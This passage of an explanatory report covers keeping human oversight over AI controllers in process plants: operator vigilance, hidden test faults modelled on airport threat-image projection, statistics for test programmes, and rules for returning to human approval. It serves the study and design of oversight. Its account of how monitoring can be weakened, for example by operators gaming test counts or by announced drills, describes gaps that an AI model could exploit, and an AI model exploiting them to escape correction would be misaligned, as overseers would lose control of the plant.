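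But the researchers knew when each fault began. In a real plant, a transmitter can drift for hours before anyone notices, so the plant has no start time from which to measure an operator's reaction. An alarm provides one, but only for faults that trigger it. Amazu and colleagues also found, in earlier work at a gas company, that the way the company stored its records made it hard to extract information about operators' behaviour. While operators still approve moves, a plant should check that its logs include screen openings and acknowledgements, so that it has a baseline.

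Singh and Mahmoud's *HITL-GUARD* describes a tool that estimates operators' awareness from the errors they make when using their displays. That may work for busy operators, but a supervisor who doesn't use the displays all night makes no such errors to measure.

The signs from the controller appear whether or not anyone is watching. If a valve sat at the edge of its permitted range 2 percent of the time in the first three months and now sits there 15 percent of the time, engineers can look for fouling or a bad sensor before anything goes wrong. Range checks should cover combinations of readings as well as single ones. At Texas City, comparing feed with product should have exposed the false level reading, which a check for off-scale values would have passed.

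All these measures also become less useful if managers use them to judge people. Operators who know that managers count the screens they open can open more without taking in the information, as a few of the Berlin students did even without that incentive.

### Giving the task back for a while

One remedy is to have operators do the automated job themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier complacency experiments. A computer monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a malfunction. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions.

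In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In another group, people did so only if they had been missing too many failures. The control groups left the gauges to the computer throughout. All the groups were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes of automation, but the two groups that used manual control noticed significantly more failures afterward.

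The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards. A plant that schedules an hour of manual control each month needs the effect to last much longer, which nobody seems to have tested. A related technique gives people searching for rare targets a burst of frequent ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the benefit wears off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to doubt that the effect of manual control lasts a month.

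Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. On average, these systems modestly improved safety measures, such as noticing and recovering from failures, by about 0.3 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.55). This average covers many kinds of switching, including extra help when people are busy. None of the studies measured whether skills lasted. Two tested how well people worked manually afterwards; one found no difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

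Frequent switching, at least, doesn't seem to disrupt people much. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants alternate between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and found no lasting loss when a task returned to manual control. But ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to do the task.

#### What manual hours cost

If operators ran a column by hand for one hour in every 12-hour shift, the plant would lose the controller's savings for a twelfth of the time. A 40 percent steam saving like the one at Yokkaichi would fall to about 37 percent.

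The added risk is harder to judge. In the earlier example, operators made four dangerous slips a year when they approved every move, and the controller made 12 dangerous errors a year. If slips are proportional to time at the controls, practising manually for one hour in twelve adds a third of a slip a year. To reduce risk overall, that practice must lower the share of controller errors that operators miss by more than 0.33/12, or about three percentage points. If operators are out of practice and slip three times as often, the share must fall by more than about eight points.

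Either improvement seems possible, though no experiment on real plants has shown one. A plant can reduce the added risk by scheduling manual hours in steady conditions with a second person present, and by making it obvious who has control. Johnson warns that operators may fail to step in if they expect the automation to handle a problem. But manual hours in steady conditions give little practice in diagnosis, so operators still need simulator drills.

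### Test faults at airports

Airports have the longest experience of testing staff with planted faults. Their threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener checking the bag presses a button on seeing a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it was a test. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, set out how the US Federal Aviation Administration would test threat image projection with a new explosives scanner. They hoped it would keep screeners alert and measure their performance, and expected test images to work better at irregular intervals than at regular ones.

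#### Whether tests make people more watchful

People are more likely to miss things that they rarely see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters on a screen to study whether adding test targets helps. It raised detection of the real targets from 68 to 76 percent in one experiment with 32 people, and from 69 to 74 percent in another with 81. False alarms didn't increase.

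The benefit was limited to what the tests contained. When students searched for two different letters but the tests used only one, they got no better at finding the other. A plant that always tests operators with a stuck level transmitter may therefore make them better at noticing only that fault. The tests should rotate through false readings, bad setpoints, stuck valves and a controller that stops updating.

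Chen and Howe got a less favourable result with simulated mammograms. They compared one reader who saw many inserted test cases with two readers who saw none, at about the same total effort. The test cases raised both correct detections and false alarms, so readers seemed more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. Each of the two experiments had only seven pairs of initial readers. Greater willingness to intervene could still benefit a plant if a missed error is far worse than a needless takeover, but the plant should count both.

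Evidence from airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Much of the performance data is also secret.

A plant should tell operators how they did on each test, especially when they missed it. But sending them a message after every quiet hour to say that the controller was right could make them more reluctant to report problems. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who learned the right answer after every decision became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because nearly every answer confirmed that nothing was there.

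#### Whether the scores mean anything

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed how 728 screeners at a European airport scored on almost 1.2 million test images over four years. They compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the test images were also more likely to catch the real items.

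The detection rates for inserted images were also too high. They averaged around 90 percent by the later years, whereas screeners caught 79 percent of the real items. One reason may be that some inserted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six, but estimated that removing the flaws that made threats easier to spot would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as harder items in the covert tests.

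About 100 images per person were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, but decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, needed closer to 200. An operator who met one test fault a month would take more than eight years to reach 100. A plant can realistically use test faults to estimate how well its operators do as a group, but it shouldn't use them to rank individuals.

#### Trying it in a control room

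Researchers have planted faults in many control-room simulators, including the ones in Idaho and Berlin, but no process plant seems to have published a trial of hidden test faults on its live displays. The alarm drills that Bridges and colleagues reported took place at working plants but didn't test whether operators would notice a fault.

A live test is riskier in a plant than at an airport. At the airport, the fake bomb exists only on the screen, and the bag waits while the screener decides. In a plant, an operator who sees a fake high level may open a real valve, and a fake normal level could hide a real rise. The safest live test is probably to show a proposed move on the controller's screen as if it were about to happen, when the software has already blocked it. A plant that wants to test false readings should do so in the simulator.

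The software should end a live test as soon as the operator responds or any real alarm sounds. It should then ask the operator to look at the true readings again, just as screeners have to re-examine a bag after finding a test image. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contained no test image. Operators could make the worse mistake of treating a real problem as a test. If a plant runs a test every month and the controller makes one dangerous error a year, 12 of the 13 problems operators see each year will be tests. They therefore have to respond to every problem as if it were real, and find out only afterwards whether it was a test.

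### How many test faults are enough

If operators notice 14 test faults in a row, managers can be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 80 percent of faults of that kind. Operators who catch exactly 80 percent would have only a 4.4 percent chance (0.8¹⁴) of noticing all 14. If operators notice 18 out of 20, managers can be equally confident only that they catch more than about 72 percent. Operators who catch exactly 80 percent would do at least that well about one time in five.

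Requiring a perfect score also fails many good crews. The table shows programmes that all support the same claim of more than 80 percent.

| Misses allowed | Test faults needed | Chance of passing if operators really catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 49% |
| 1 | 22 | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% |

The plant has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 14 tests, sees a miss and then extends the programme to 22, it has two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95 percent.

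The staff time needed for testing depends mostly on how well the plant hides the timing of the fault. If each test takes a four-hour, mostly uneventful simulator session with two operators and an instructor, fourteen tests take 168 person-hours. One-hour sessions would cut that to 42, but operators would know to expect a fault within the hour.

Announcing a drill has the same effect. Suppose operators catch 70 percent of faults on an ordinary night and 95 percent when they know a drill is coming. Their chance of catching 14 in a row is less than 1 percent without a warning and 49 percent with one, so a plant with a serious problem could pass about half the time. To be fair to operators, managers can tell them that drills happen without saying when. Managers should also vary the fault between crews, since the first crew will talk to the next one.

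Even hidden tests change what they measure, because people who regularly meet test faults expect more faults. A good result therefore applies only while the plant keeps testing, and managers who stop the programme because everyone passed can no longer rely on it.

### When to go back to approvals

Before the plant starts closed-loop operation, it should write down which events will end that operation. Otherwise the decision falls to people under pressure to keep production going. Most of these events are ordinary changes that make earlier evidence less relevant.

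| Event | What the plant no longer knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss too many test faults | Whether they would catch a real one | Return to advisory mode and review the misses |
| Engineers retrain the model | Whether its past running hours still count | Return to shadow running, then advisory mode |
| A new feedstock arrives | Whether the controller can handle it | Return to advisory mode until the log covers the new feed |
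| Someone replaces or moves a sensor | Whether the controller gets a true reading | Use conventional control until engineers have checked it |
| The company cuts a post | Whether the crew can cope with the worst hour | Keep the post until the smaller crew has passed a site-wide drill |

Advisory mode wouldn't help with a bad sensor, because the operator would see the same wrong number as the controller.

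If operators miss even a single test fault that could have led to an explosion and that no interlock would have stopped, the plant should restore approvals at once. For lesser faults, automatically restoring approvals after every miss would be too sensitive, because operators who catch 95 percent of test faults still have about an even chance of missing at least one of 14. A rule of three misses in 20 tests would work better. Operators who catch 95 percent would trigger it about 8 percent of the time, and those who catch 70 percent would trigger it 96 percent of the time.

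Operators may resent a rule that reacts to their mistakes. In Johnson's analysis, systems that shifted work when people's performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent benefits, although that trigger worked well in the 1996 gauge experiment. It probably helps to treat the return as practice for the whole crew, without penalizing the person who missed the fault.

The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that any operator on shift should be able to end closed-loop operation without asking. For retraining, new feed and sensor changes, the plant can make the return to human review a required step in its ordinary change procedure. Restarting closed-loop operation should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for production targets. The approval could also expire every few months unless that person renews it, so that the plant returns to human review if the renewal is neglected.

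### Why going back is hard

One well-documented reversal involved self-driving cars. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company halted driverless operation across the United States. In 2024, Cruise resumed driving in a few cities with people behind the wheel, and that December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service.

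Cruise could put human drivers back in its cars because the cars still had steering wheels and many people can drive. A plant would find this harder, because few people can run its particular distillation column. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works perhaps 1,800 of them. A plant that has cut such a post has to find and train about five operators to restore it. If its experienced staff have left, the trainees may have to learn from colleagues who have only supervised the AI.

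The remaining staff may not have time for approvals either. At the earlier rate of 72 minutes per controller, a supervisor of six controllers would spend more than seven hours of a 12-hour shift approving moves, and would probably start approving them by reflex. Requiring approval for only the largest 5% of moves would take about 22 minutes for all six, so it is a more realistic way for a plant that has already reduced its crew to bring back approvals. The action limits and interlocks would then have to catch slow errors made up of many small moves.

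A company can keep a full return to human-in-the-loop control possible by leaving operator posts in place until the controller has been through at least a year of feeds, seasons and start-ups with hidden tests. Keeping these posts reduces the project's savings, so the original budget should account for them. The company should also rehearse the return by running each unit in advisory mode for a week every year with the normal roster. If the crew can't keep up, the plant should add operators or put some units under conventional control before an incident forces it to.
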